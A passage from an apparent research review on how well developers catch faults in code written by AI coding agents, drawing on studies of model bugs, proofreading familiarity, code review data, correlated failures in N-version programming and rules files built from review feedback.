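Some faulty code is itself common. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) notes that models learn from human code that contains mistakes, and that the models' bugs often overlap with common human errors. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested models on code that developers had once got wrong. On one type of statement, the small model Gemma-7b produced the correct line 16 times and the known buggy line 15 times, and another 64 results were classed as non-compliant. The survey also reports that as models improve, low-level bugs become rarer and errors of logic and meaning become more prominent.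 Such errors can be made up entirely of familiar-looking lines.

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, come closest to testing whether a model's faults are unsurprising. They had four open models write short programs, tested them, and compared the models' confidence in the programs that passed with their confidence in those that failed. For one task, the correct program compared every pair of elements in a list and the faulty one compared only neighbours, yet the model's average confidence was similar for both. In failing programs, the models' confidence was often high even at the tokens where it was lowest. Training a model to follow instructions could make it more certain of its failing programs without making it any better at telling them from the passing ones.

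Rathnasuriya and Yang scored 17 measures of uncertainty by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing program is rated riskier than a randomly chosen passing one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best measure for each combination of model and test set scored between 0.598 and 0.696, which is weak, but surprise was also a weak signal in human code. If the scores in the study by Ray and colleagues followed bell curves, surprise would detect faults in that human-written code with an AUC of about 0.57 across all fixes and 0.65 for the smallest ones.

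These figures therefore don't support the idea that faults in a model's code are less surprising than faults in a person's, but the comparison is too loose to refute it. Ray and colleagues scored single lines against the rest of a project, while Rathnasuriya and Yang scored whole programs that belonged to no project. Rathnasuriya and Yang's best result was also picked from 17 measures, some of which used several attempts at the program or another model's assessment of it. The four models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and developers may not find the same code surprising as models do.

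The fault in a model's code can also be very small. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, looked for the smallest change that would make failing programs pass their tests. For GPT-4o's failures on one set of short tasks, other models found repairs that changed 7.5 tokens on average, or 16% of the program. In one example, the only wrong token was `>=`. Gros and Devanbu then trained classifiers on the internal activity of a small model to predict which lines needed editing. Their skill score was about 0.2, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average rate and 1 is perfect. The small model's internal activity therefore contained some information about where the faults were, but a developer can't see that information by reading the code.

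Model-written code is also more uniform to begin with. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 pairs of Python, Java and C functions, each with a human version and one that a model wrote from the same description. The models' functions were about half as long and followed more repetitive templates. These findings describe the models' code as a whole, not how far a fault stands out from the lines around it. No published study seems to have placed human and model-written faults in the same project and scored both against the sound code nearby.

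### How a uniform style could expose faults

Uniform code may also make some faults easier to see. When every contributor writes differently, much of what looks odd is harmless. In one case that Ray and colleagues describe, a new logging statement scored as highly surprising only because the project had never contained anything like it. A reader who stops at every such line has less attention left for the faulty ones. A reversed condition might be the only thing that looks wrong in code where names and layout never vary.

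A reader's sensitivity to odd-looking faults, d′, is roughly the gap in surprise between faulty and sound lines divided by the spread of surprise among lines in general. To take invented numbers, a gap of 1 bit and a spread of 2 bits give a d′ of 0.5. If a uniform style narrows the spread to 1.25 bits without changing the gap, d′ rises to 0.8. If the gap also shrinks to 0.5 bits, d′ falls to 0.4.

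Whether the gap shrinks depends on why the fault looked odd. If an agent ignores the project's helper function and writes its own faulty version with names that don't fit the project, that fault becomes much less noticeable once the agent learns the project's naming. A reversed condition looks as odd as before because its oddness didn't come from style, and the copied `maxChunkSize` didn't stand out to begin with.

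One result from Ray and colleagues supports the optimistic view. When they ranked lines by raw cross-entropy and inspected the top 5%, they did only 17% better than random order. They then compared each line with others of its kind, such as loops with loops and declarations with declarations, and gave more weight to kinds that had often been faulty. This made the ranking more than twice as good as random. Part of the gain came from the record of past faults, but comparing lines of the same kind also helped in nearly every project. Removing harmless variation can therefore make faults easier for a program to find.

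Nobody has shown the same for human readers. They may read less of each change when the style is uniform, and they would then miss any faults in the lines they skip, even if they notice more in the lines they read.

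## Whether familiarity hides errors or exposes them

Proofreading experiments offer some evidence about how familiarity affects readers, though they used prose, not code. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have asked people to find errors in passages they already knew, and the results conflict, partly because "familiar" can mean several things. A developer may know what a piece of code should do, remember writing it, know its author's habits, or find that it looks like their own work. If the developer's and the agent's styles have merged, only the last of these is guaranteed. The other kinds may develop over the same months and could affect the audit differently.

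### Proofreading a text one has read before

In *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy (1983) tested whether knowing a passage affects how well people find misspellings in it, such as "ahout" for "about". In one condition, people read correct versions of short passages several times, then looked for errors in versions with misspellings. In the other, they looked for errors in passages they had never seen. Burgoyne (2019), in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, a doctoral dissertation that reviews this research, reports that people found about 10% more errors in the passages they knew and also worked faster.

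In *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy and Begin (1984) removed a possible flaw in an earlier study's design and again found that people caught errors faster and more accurately in familiar passages. The readers were still processing both the look of the words and their meaning, which is evidence that they weren't just scanning for odd strings of letters. Levy and Begin favor the explanation that someone who already understands a passage needs less effort to follow it and has more attention left for the words.

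In *Processing changes across reading encounters*, Levy, Newell and colleagues (1986) replaced words with other real words that did not fit, for example by swapping "sale" and "sail" or "loved" and "unloved", so readers could not find the errors by scanning for odd letters. Familiarity with the text helped readers find these errors too. In another experiment, people read a passage faster with experience even when the typescript changed between readings, so the gain in speed came from knowing the passage rather than from having seen the same shapes on the page.

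In *Fluent Rereading*, Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead (1992) had people read the same text four or five times and cross out misspellings, which were different each time. The readers got faster with repetition and caught misspellings at least as well as before. This may not hold for a developer who works with an agent for months, since the developer sees far more repetition and has no instructions to mark every error.

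These experiments resemble a common kind of audit, in which an agent edits a file the developer knows well. The developer can compare the new version with a correct one they remember. When the agent writes a new file, the developer has no earlier version to compare it with, even if the style closely matches their own.

### Proofreading one's own writing

Writers often say they cannot see their own mistakes. Daneman and Stainton tested this in 1993, in experiments that Burgoyne describes. Students spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. The researchers then planted errors in the essays and told the students they had done so. One group proofread their own essays, and another proofread an unfamiliar essay by someone else. A third group proofread someone else's essay after reading a correct version of it three times.

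Students who had studied someone else's essay found 7% more errors than those who saw one for the first time, which agrees with Levy's results. But students who proofread their own essays did worst, finding 20% fewer errors than those who had studied someone else's. Daneman and Stainton's explanation is that the writers remembered their essays so well that a few words brought back the rest, and they read what they expected to find.

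The handicap disappeared in a second experiment, in which students proofread their essays two weeks after writing them and did as well as students who had studied someone else's essay. The problem seemed to be a very fresh memory of the text rather than authorship itself, which is one reason to consider a delay before review. However, both experiments used small samples.

Later research on collaborative writing found the reverse. A computer program replaced small grammatical words with other real words in two passages, one written by the participant and one by somebody else. Participants were better at finding and correcting the errors in their own passages. The researchers concluded that an error stands out when somebody else has put it into a text you know well. They also suggested that substantial changes could weaken this advantage by making the text less familiar to its writer.

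How people become familiar with a text also seems to matter. In other experiments, participants prepared for proofreading by copying out a passage, by judging whether sentences described drawings, or by composing text of their own. All three made them proofread faster. Copying and judging also made them more accurate, but composing did not, even though it produced the strongest feeling of familiarity. A developer's feeling of familiarity with code may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will check it.

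Burgoyne ran two eye-tracking experiments with 163 people in all. The first closely followed the design of Daneman and Stainton, but the students who proofread their own essays found slightly more errors than the others. Burgoyne suspected that they did not know their essays well enough for familiarity to hinder their proofreading. So in the second experiment, half of the 100 participants studied the essay before proofreading it. Each essay contained 20 planted errors.

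| Essay | Errors found | Time spent proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Own, not studied | 85.4% | 181 seconds |
| Own, studied | 82.8% | 163 seconds |
| Someone else's, not studied | 85.6% | 183 seconds |
| Someone else's, studied | 88.8% | 197 seconds |

The two groups that had studied an essay ranked in the order the earlier theory predicts, but the gap between them was only 6 percentage points, or about one error in 20, and fell just short of statistical significance. The difference in time between those groups was significant. The people who had studied their own essays also made fewer fixations (the pauses in which the eye takes in words), averaging 707 against 857. If knowing their own text very well did harm their proofreading, one reason may be that they looked at less of it.

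Burgoyne pooled the comparisons from both experiments and found that people were 0.11 standard deviations worse at proofreading their own work, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 worse to 0.35 better. Based on the spread of scores in the second experiment, that interval is about 6 percentage points worse to 4 points better. The calculation treated two sessions with the same students as independent, so the true uncertainty may be a little different. Burgoyne estimates that a study would need 4,298 participants for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations.

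There is stronger evidence that reading a correct version first helps people find errors in a text than that having written the text makes them miss errors. Writers may do worse when the text is very fresh in their minds, but this effect is too uncertain to rely on, and one set of experiments suggests the opposite.

In one respect, these experiments resemble auditing an agent more than ordinary self-editing, because the experimenters planted errors that the writers had not made, much as an agent might introduce a fault into a project that a developer knows. Burgoyne's participants found 88% of the misspellings and 83% of the wrong words. The wrong words are more like the faults a developer has to find, since a compiler rejects many of the coding equivalents of a misspelling.

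The experiments do not test merged style, though. In nearly all of them, familiar readers already knew the actual sentences, whereas a developer reading a new change knows only its style. Other research on reading has found that people miss more spelling errors in words that are easy to predict from context. If that holds for code, a merged style could slightly hinder developers in finding errors, even though knowing the content helps.

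### Judging one's own reasoning

Much of auditing is closer to finding a flaw in an argument than to finding a wrong word. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people judge their own arguments more leniently than other people's. They gave 237 people, recruited online, five short logic problems each. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and wrote down their reason for choosing it.

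Participants then saw the same problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and with someone else's answer and explanation, and could change their minds. For one problem, the experimenters presented the participant's real answer and explanation as another person's and gave a false reminder of the participant's own answer. The false reminder showed the most common wrong answer to participants who had answered correctly, and the correct answer to those who had not.

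Among participants who did not notice the swap, 56% rejected their own argument, which they took for a stranger's. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figure was 58%. These participants rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often than those for right answers (66% against 41% in the first experiment, 69% against 43% in the second), so they were not simply hostile to a stranger's reasoning.

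These percentages exclude everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed the swap, which was 53% of participants in the first experiment and 46% in the second. The exclusion was necessary because someone who recognises their own argument is no longer judging it as another person's. This cautious approach probably also excluded many people who had been fooled, since only about a third of those who said they had noticed in the first experiment could identify the right problem.

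The exclusion also changed the make-up of the group. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly said they noticed, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly, so a larger share of the remaining participants had bad arguments to reject. Assuming the excluded participants would otherwise have rejected right and wrong arguments at the same rates as the rest, including them would lower the overall figures only slightly, from 56% and 58% to about 53% and 54%. This correction doesn't account for other differences between the groups. People who remember their reasoning well enough to recognise it may also check it differently, and the results don't cover them.

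The second experiment also showed how the same people treated their reasoning when they knew it was theirs. They first gave a quick answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it, and could change the answer while writing. If we count a wrong answer as a fault and rejecting an answer as an objection, we can calculate the measures of sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) introduced earlier. The table covers the participants who did not notice the swap, on the problem where it later occurred.

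| What participants judged | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own quick answer, while arguing for it | 20% | 24% | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Their own argument, presented as someone else's | 69% | 43% | 0.7 | −0.2 |

While defending their own answers, participants showed no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′ was slightly negative, but well within chance). When they saw their own arguments presented as a stranger's, they objected more readily and were somewhat better at telling good reasoning from bad. Greater suspicion alone would have produced a smaller change.

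Some of the increase in rejections may come from reluctance to change answers. To reject the argument, participants only had to keep the answer that the experimenters had falsely attributed to them, and most people keep the answer they have. In the second experiment, 67 of the 86 people who were later fooled had kept their quick answer to that problem while arguing for it. But this reluctance does not explain why participants rejected more of the bad arguments than of the good ones.

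Another difficulty is that authorship and disagreement changed together. Participants thought both that the argument was someone else's and that its conclusion differed from their own. Trouche and colleagues point to earlier research in which people were lenient towards any argument whose conclusion they accepted, whoever had made it. Agreement may therefore matter more than authorship. If so, developers will be lenient towards an agent's code when it implements the solution they asked for, even if it looks nothing like their own, and more critical when they would have solved the problem differently, even if the style matches.

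The experiment also tested the reverse of the concern about merged style. Trouche and colleagues led people to mistake their own reasoning for someone else's, whereas the concern is that developers will treat the agent's reasoning as their own. This would plausibly make them more lenient, but the experiment did not test it.

### Misremembering who wrote what

People can treat an agent's work as their own in this way only if they lose track of where it came from. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) is about users who "misremember what they created with AI or without", and it distinguishes item memory (remembering that one has met something before) from source memory (remembering where, when and how). A developer may remember that a project has a function for closing accounts but forget whether they or the agent wrote it.

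According to the leading theory of source memory, people infer where a memory came from using its features rather than looking up a stored label. These features include how the thing looked, when and where they met it, how they felt, and what mental work they did to produce it. When material from different sources is alike, these features are less distinctive, so people should confuse the sources more often. *The AI Memory Gap* cites recent experiments on AI-assisted writing that support this prediction, as well as evidence that people overestimate their ability to tell where a text came from, especially when they think that quirks of style give it away.

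If a developer's style merged with the agent's, the look of the code would no longer help show who wrote it, though other clues would remain, such as memory. A developer who spent an afternoon working out how to handle refunds across time zones may remember the effort, and would have no such memory of a function the agent produced in a minute. But many functions are short and routine, and writing them leaves little memory.

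Confusion about authorship probably matters little when a developer first reviews a change, because they have just given the agent the task and know the code is its work. It could matter months later, when the agent submits a change that relies on an older function. A developer who wrongly remembers writing and testing that function may not open it. The audit would then fail at its first link, looking, because of a mistaken memory rather than complacency. The project's history may record who wrote the function, but a developer who feels sure has no reason to check.

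This sequence is an inference, since *The AI Memory Gap* notes that researchers know little about source memory for work people create interactively with AI. Researchers would need separate experiments to show that developers misremember who wrote the code, that a merged style makes this worse, and that the mistake then changes how they review.

### Reviewers who know the file or the author

Familiarity looks more favourable in data from real code reviews. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) examined 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system project. They identified 516 reviews in which a reviewer had caught a security defect and 374 in which reviewers had approved a change that contained one. They then looked for differences between the two groups, as medical researchers do in a case-control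 study when they compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't.

The researchers found reviews that had caught a security defect by searching comments for security-related words and reading the results. To find reviews that had missed one, they traced security defects the project later fixed back to the changes that introduced them. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how each of 12 review characteristics was related to catching the defect, holding the others constant.

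The model's results are odds ratios. The odds of a catch are the probability of catching the defect divided by the probability of missing it. An odds ratio is the number by which those odds are multiplied when a characteristic increases by one unit, so a ratio above 1 means that higher values of the characteristic were associated with more catches. The table lists the characteristics most closely related to familiarity.

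| Characteristic | Unit | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Past reviews between this reviewer and this author | One review | 1.01 |
| The reviewer's past reviews of anyone's code | One review | 0.99 |
| Share of the file's past reviews in which the reviewer took part | From none to all | 1.83 |
| Share of the file's lines that the developer had modified | From none to all | 1.52, not significant |
| Past commits to the file by anyone | One commit | 0.97 |

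The odds ratio for past reviews between the same two people is only 1.01, but it applies to each review. After 50 more reviews together, the odds of catching a defect would multiply by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6, which would raise a 50% chance to 62%. Because the published ratio is rounded, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.1. Paul and colleagues suggest that people who regularly review each other's code learn each other's styles, strengths and weaknesses, and so know where to look for mistakes.

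The result for past commits may only mean that defects are harder to spot in long files that change often. The count includes changes by anyone, even people who had nothing to do with the review, so it doesn't show that reviewers get worse as they get to know a file. The count was also so closely correlated with file length that the researchers kept only one of the two in the model. A reviewer's share of a file's past reviews is a better measure of their familiarity with it, and a higher share was associated with more catches.

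Reviewers who had done more reviews overall tended to catch fewer security defects. Paul and colleagues suggest that people who review a great deal may become tired and less careful, have less time for each change, or lack the special skills that security defects require. The number of past reviews also stands in for how much code a reviewer had written, because the two measures were too closely related to include both.

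Each time a reviewer checks a regular partner's code, both counts go up by one. Multiplying the two ratios, 1.01 × 0.99, gives almost exactly 1, so in this model the apparent benefit of knowing an author better roughly cancels the apparent harm of having done one more review. Reviewing a stranger's code would bring only the harm. The calculation is rough, because the ratios are rounded and the model allowed the effect of total reviews to vary with their number. But it is relevant to a developer who reviews one agent's changes all day, getting to know the agent while doing a large number of reviews.

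The study cannot show that familiarity caused the catches. The model included the size of the change and whether it was a bug fix, among other things, but not the type of defect, which strongly affected whether reviewers caught it. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous and 73 of 83 race conditions, where the result depends on the timing of concurrent operations. But they caught only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly and 3 of 65 cases where code used a resource after releasing it. If regular partners tended to work on parts of the system where defects were easier to see, they would seem better at reviewing than they were.

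Past reviews between the same two people also explained little about whether reviewers caught or missed a defect. They accounted for 1.2% of the variation in the model, compared with 8.6% for the reviewer's total reviews and 16.2% for the number of directories the change touched. A developer worried about missing a defect might gain more from asking the agent for smaller changes than from becoming more familiar with it.

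Paul and colleagues also cite *Characteristics of useful code reviews*, a 2015 study at Microsoft by Bosu, Greiler and Bird, as finding that experienced developers give more useful feedback. But a comment can improve a change without identifying a fault, so more useful feedback doesn't necessarily mean a higher catch rate. The Chromium OS results also suggest that the kind of experience matters. Experience with the file and with the author was associated with more catches, while a large number of reviews overall was associated with fewer.

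A developer who reviews an agent's changes to the same files for months can gain both helpful kinds of experience: knowing the files and knowing where the agent tends to go wrong. This knowledge should remain useful even if the developer's and agent's coding styles merge, because it doesn't depend on the agent's code looking unfamiliar. It may not hold for a new version of the model, which could make different mistakes while following the same rules file and writing in the same style.

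### Separating style from knowledge

*A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024, since updated) identifies 327 studies of code review from 2013 to November 2025. Some of them develop tools that recommend a reviewer whose expertise suits the change, which makes sense only if knowing the code helps. Yang and colleagues mention research on the human side of review, including demographic bias, social influence, mental workload and the tone of comments, but they don't mention whether the reviewer and the author write alike.

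None of the experiments or field data above varied whether code was in the reviewer's own style. An experimenter could vary this without changing what the code does. Each developer would supply samples of their own work. A program would then rename identifiers and reformat code in a set of unfamiliar changes, putting half into that developer's style and half into another, equally consistent style. Only some of the changes would contain seeded faults. All the developers would know that an agent had written the changes, so beliefs about authorship would not differ.

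Half of the developers could also study a correct earlier version of the code, as Levy's readers did with their passages. The experimenter could then compare the effect of knowing the content with the effect of recognising the style. Logs of the files each developer opened would show whether developers missed faults because they looked at less of the code or because they noticed less in the files they opened. The faults should include some that renaming could not disguise, such as a reversed condition, and others that depend on a mistaken assumption.

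Such an experiment would need many participants. For two separate groups of equal size, the total number required for a 95% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, at the usual 5% level of significance, is approximately

N = 4 × (1.96 + 1.64)² / d²

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 210 developers. If style had an effect as small as the one Burgoyne found for people's own writing, detecting it would take more than 4,000. Having each developer review code in both styles would reduce these numbers, because the experimenter could compare each person with themselves. Detecting a small effect would still take a large study, so finding no difference among 20 or 30 developers would not show that style has no effect.

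## Errors the developer and the agent have in common

A careful audit can still miss a fault if the developer shares the mistaken assumption behind it. Suppose an online shop's terms let customers cancel an order within 14 days after the day of delivery. If goods arrive on 1 March, the last day to cancel is 15 March. The developer misread the terms months ago and believes the delivery day counts as the first of the 14, which would make the last day 14 March. They wrote in the agent's rules file, "Customers have 14 days to cancel, counting the day of delivery."

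The agent follows the rule and sets the deadline to `delivered + timedelta(days=13)`, which means 13 days after delivery. It also writes a test to check that the program rejects a cancellation on 15 March, and the test passes. During the review, the developer notices the 13 because the terms say 14. They count the days on a calendar, starting with 1 March, arrive at 14 March and approve the change. The shop will now reject every cancellation made on the last permitted day.

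The code, the test and the developer's review were all based on the same belief, so a longer review would not have helped.

The rule also removed a chance to discover the mistake. Without it, the agent might have read the terms correctly and added 14 days. The developer would then have objected to correct code, but the disagreement might have led them to reread the terms.

### How shared difficulty raises the escape rate

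A developer and an agent can also go wrong on the same tasks without either having misled the other, because some tasks are hard for both. For a task x, let a(x) be the chance that the agent makes an error, and m(x) the chance that the auditor misses that error. The chance that a fault escapes on that task is a(x) × m(x). If E stands for the average over all tasks, the overall escape rate is

E[a × m] = E[a] × E[m] + Cov(a, m)

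The last term is the covariance, the average of (a(x) − E[a]) × (m(x) − E[m]). It is positive if the agent errs most on the tasks where the auditor is most likely to miss the error, and negative if the auditor is strongest where the agent is weakest. Suppose that half of 1,000 tasks are easy and half are hard:

| Tasks | a | m | Faults | Escaped faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
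| 500 hard | 0.18 | 0.8 | 90 | 72 |
| All 1,000 | 0.10 (average) | 0.50 (average) | 100 | 74 |

Multiplying the two averages, which assumes independence, gives an escape rate of 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.050, or 50 escaped faults. The true rate is 0.074, and the difference of 0.024 is the covariance of a and m. On each half of the tasks, a differs from its average by 0.08 and m by 0.3, in the same direction, and 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.024. If the two values of m were exchanged, so that the auditor was good at the hard tasks and poor at the easy ones, only 26 faults would escape.

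The covariance also affects how researchers should measure auditing. If they planted equal numbers of faults in easy and hard tasks, this developer would catch half of them. But the agent makes most of its own faults in hard tasks, so the developer catches only 26% of the agent's faults overall.

The formula adapts a result about N-version programming, in which engineers run several separately written versions of a program and accept the majority's answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why even programmers who never communicate are unlikely to achieve this. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x. For two versions picked at random,

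P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), is positive unless every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with a probability of 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with a probability of 0.26, not the 0.25 expected of independent coins, even though neither coin influences the other. In one hypothetical case with more realistic numbers, a system needed 17 versions to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, while five would be enough if failures were independent.

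*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the covariance between two methods' patterns replaces the variance. A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so versions developed by two suitably different methods could in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

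The same mathematics applies to finding faults in a single program, which is closer to auditing. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that applying one technique twice finds fewer faults than it would if the two attempts were independent, because a fault missed the first time is probably hard for that technique to find. A developer who rereads a change the same way would have this problem. Two different techniques can find more faults, provided that each is good at finding the ones the other tends to miss.

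### Programs written independently

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, 27 students each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

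Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

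Four of the students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic the two comparisons are equivalent, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer. Knight and Leveson attribute this mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, not to the specification. A reviewer with the same gap in their knowledge could have studied the comparison carefully and still approved it.

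Errors can coincide even when people do not share a misconception. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that some programs failed on the same inputs because of apparently different mistakes. Certain inputs were special cases that caused trouble in several parts of the problem. An agent and the developer auditing it could likewise get the same difficult case wrong for different reasons.

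Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment, arguing that the problem was small, the testing inadequate and the development process casual. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

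In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argue that different faults can make programs fail together, so identical faults are the wrong thing to count. The UCLA team had not tested whether failures were independent. Knight and Leveson also note that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. It had studied 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended.

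The NASA result is the strongest part of the reply because it makes a careless process an unlikely explanation. The critics' point about scale has more force, since the 27 programs had at most about 1,000 lines each and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they tested. Knight and Leveson also suggest that people who write test data are likely to make the same errors as the programmers, as happened with the shop's cancellation test.

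### Whether agents and people err on the same tasks

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed all 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million further inputs. On 429 of those inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

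The most common mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points lie almost in a line. Programs from different agents and in all three languages contained this error. Some other failures came from the specification being ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

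Ron and colleagues still found that combining programs helped. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 when three programs voted. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and the mean for the other 47 was about 173. In 5,452 of the 17,296 possible trios, the vote still went wrong on some inputs because at least two of the programs failed together.

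Using different models seems to help, but only partly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 contest-style problems. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%, which is a reason for caution about AI reviewers that use the same model that wrote the code.

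An audit pairs a model with a person, and there is less evidence about how their errors coincide. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) studied "atoms of confusion", small, legal code patterns that people often misread. One example is `R = 3 + V1++`, which adds the old value of `V1` to 3 before increasing `V1`. The study compared a model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, with recordings of brain activity from programmers reading the same code. Perplexity peaked where the recordings showed signs of confusion, and higher peaks accompanied stronger brain responses.

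But a model can find code surprising and still interpret it correctly. Van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, asked models to predict the output of C++ programs with and without such patterns. Increments like `V1++` did not make any of the models less accurate. But ChatGPT predicted all five outputs correctly for programs without base-8 numbers and only two for programs with them, because it read those numbers as ordinary decimals. This is only a pilot study, with five samples per pattern, but it suggests that people and models share only some difficulties.

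Neither study asked people to audit a model's errors, and no published experiment appears to have measured Cov(a, m) for developers and their agents. The covariance is probably positive for many kinds of fault, since models learn from human code and reproduce some common human bugs. Ambiguous requirements should also raise it if the developer and the agent favour the same wrong reading. Over months of close work, developers could raise it further by writing their own misconceptions into the agent's instructions.

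### Selection by feedback

Most corrections a developer gives an agent are presumably sound, and an agent that turns them into rules should repeat the corrected mistakes less often. But a developer can only correct the faults they notice, so the rules mainly remove the kinds they are good at catching and leave the kinds they tend to miss. This selection by feedback lowers the catch rate even if the developer audits as well as before.

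Suppose an agent's work over some period contains 100 faults. The developer catches 90% of the 60 faults that are easy for them to spot and 20% of the 40 that are hard. The agent then learns rules that prevent 90% of the easy faults, and does the same amount of work again.

| Faults | Before the rules: present / caught / escaped | After the rules: present / caught / escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to spot | 60 / 54 / 6 | 6 / 5.4 / 0.6 |
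| Hard to spot | 40 / 8 / 32 | 40 / 8 / 32 |
| Total | 100 / 62 / 38 | 46 / 13.4 / 32.6 |

The catch rate falls from 62% to 29%, yet fewer faults escape. A lower catch rate can therefore accompany a safer result, and it does not prove that the developer has become complacent or lost skill. A researcher would have to use comparable seeded faults at both times to find out whether the developer has changed, and count the escaped faults to find out whether the software has become safer.

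The developer sees neither of these things directly. They see that the number of faults they find has dropped by 78%, while the number that escape has dropped by only 14%. They could easily conclude that the agent has improved more than it has. If they then left two in every five changes unread, about 38 faults would escape again, eliminating the benefit of the rules.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in N-version programming. Debugging makes each version more reliable, but it may also make the versions less diverse and so reduce the benefit of combining them.

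*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a working system of this kind at Microsoft. Whenever a developer accepts a review comment about a mistake that could plausibly recur, the team adds a rule to the agents' shared rules file. Before submitting code, the agents go through a checklist based on these rules. Over four weeks and 11 recorded sessions, the number of behavioural rules grew from 5 to 18. One rule prohibited agents from closing a network client that another part of the program manages, and another addressed a logical condition that was always true.

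Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine classes of error after adding rules against them and found no recurrences in 74 "session-exposures". That figure overstates how often the rules were tested, because it counts every later session once for each rule already in force, whether or not the agent had an opportunity to make the mistake. Only four of the 11 sessions consisted mainly of generating code. The study also had no comparison group without the rules. The result fits the idea that rules suppress the faults reviewers notice, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is.

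Reviewers reported spending less time on mechanical problems and more on design. In 36 reviews, 14% of comments were about mechanical correctness or style, and 66% were about architecture, interfaces between components or performance. Selection by feedback would produce this pattern, but Aggarwal and Ghalaty give no earlier breakdown for comparison.

Aggarwal and Ghalaty did not measure missed faults, so their results can't show whether the reviewers caught a smaller share of faults or whether fewer faults reached users. They mention the "defect escape rate" only as something to measure in a future controlled trial.

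They also warn that incorrect rules amplify errors, and their own file contained one that was too broad. It required agents to close every resource of a certain type, including the network clients that the later rule required them to leave open. The team narrowed the rule after a code review exposed the contradiction. The system's automatic checks could not have determined which rule was right, because they verify only that the file has the required form. They would not have caught the shop's mistaken rule about cancellations either.

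Three of the 18 rules came from failures in production, caused by faults that reviewers had missed. Such rules can reduce the hard-to-spot faults that review comments leave behind. If user reports had also helped to prevent a quarter of these faults in the example above, the number escaping would have fallen from 32.6 to 24.6. In the shop example, a complaint from a customer who tried to cancel on 15 March could reveal the mistake that both the review and the test had missed.

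## How reliable automation reduces checking

When most of an agent's changes turn out to be sound, a developer has less reason to check the next one. The same is true for people who supervise other kinds of automation, and aviation researchers were writing about pilots' "complacency" by the early 1980s. Their experiments show that checking can decline within minutes. It is harder to say how much of that decline is a mistake, because checking takes time and a good system needs less of it.

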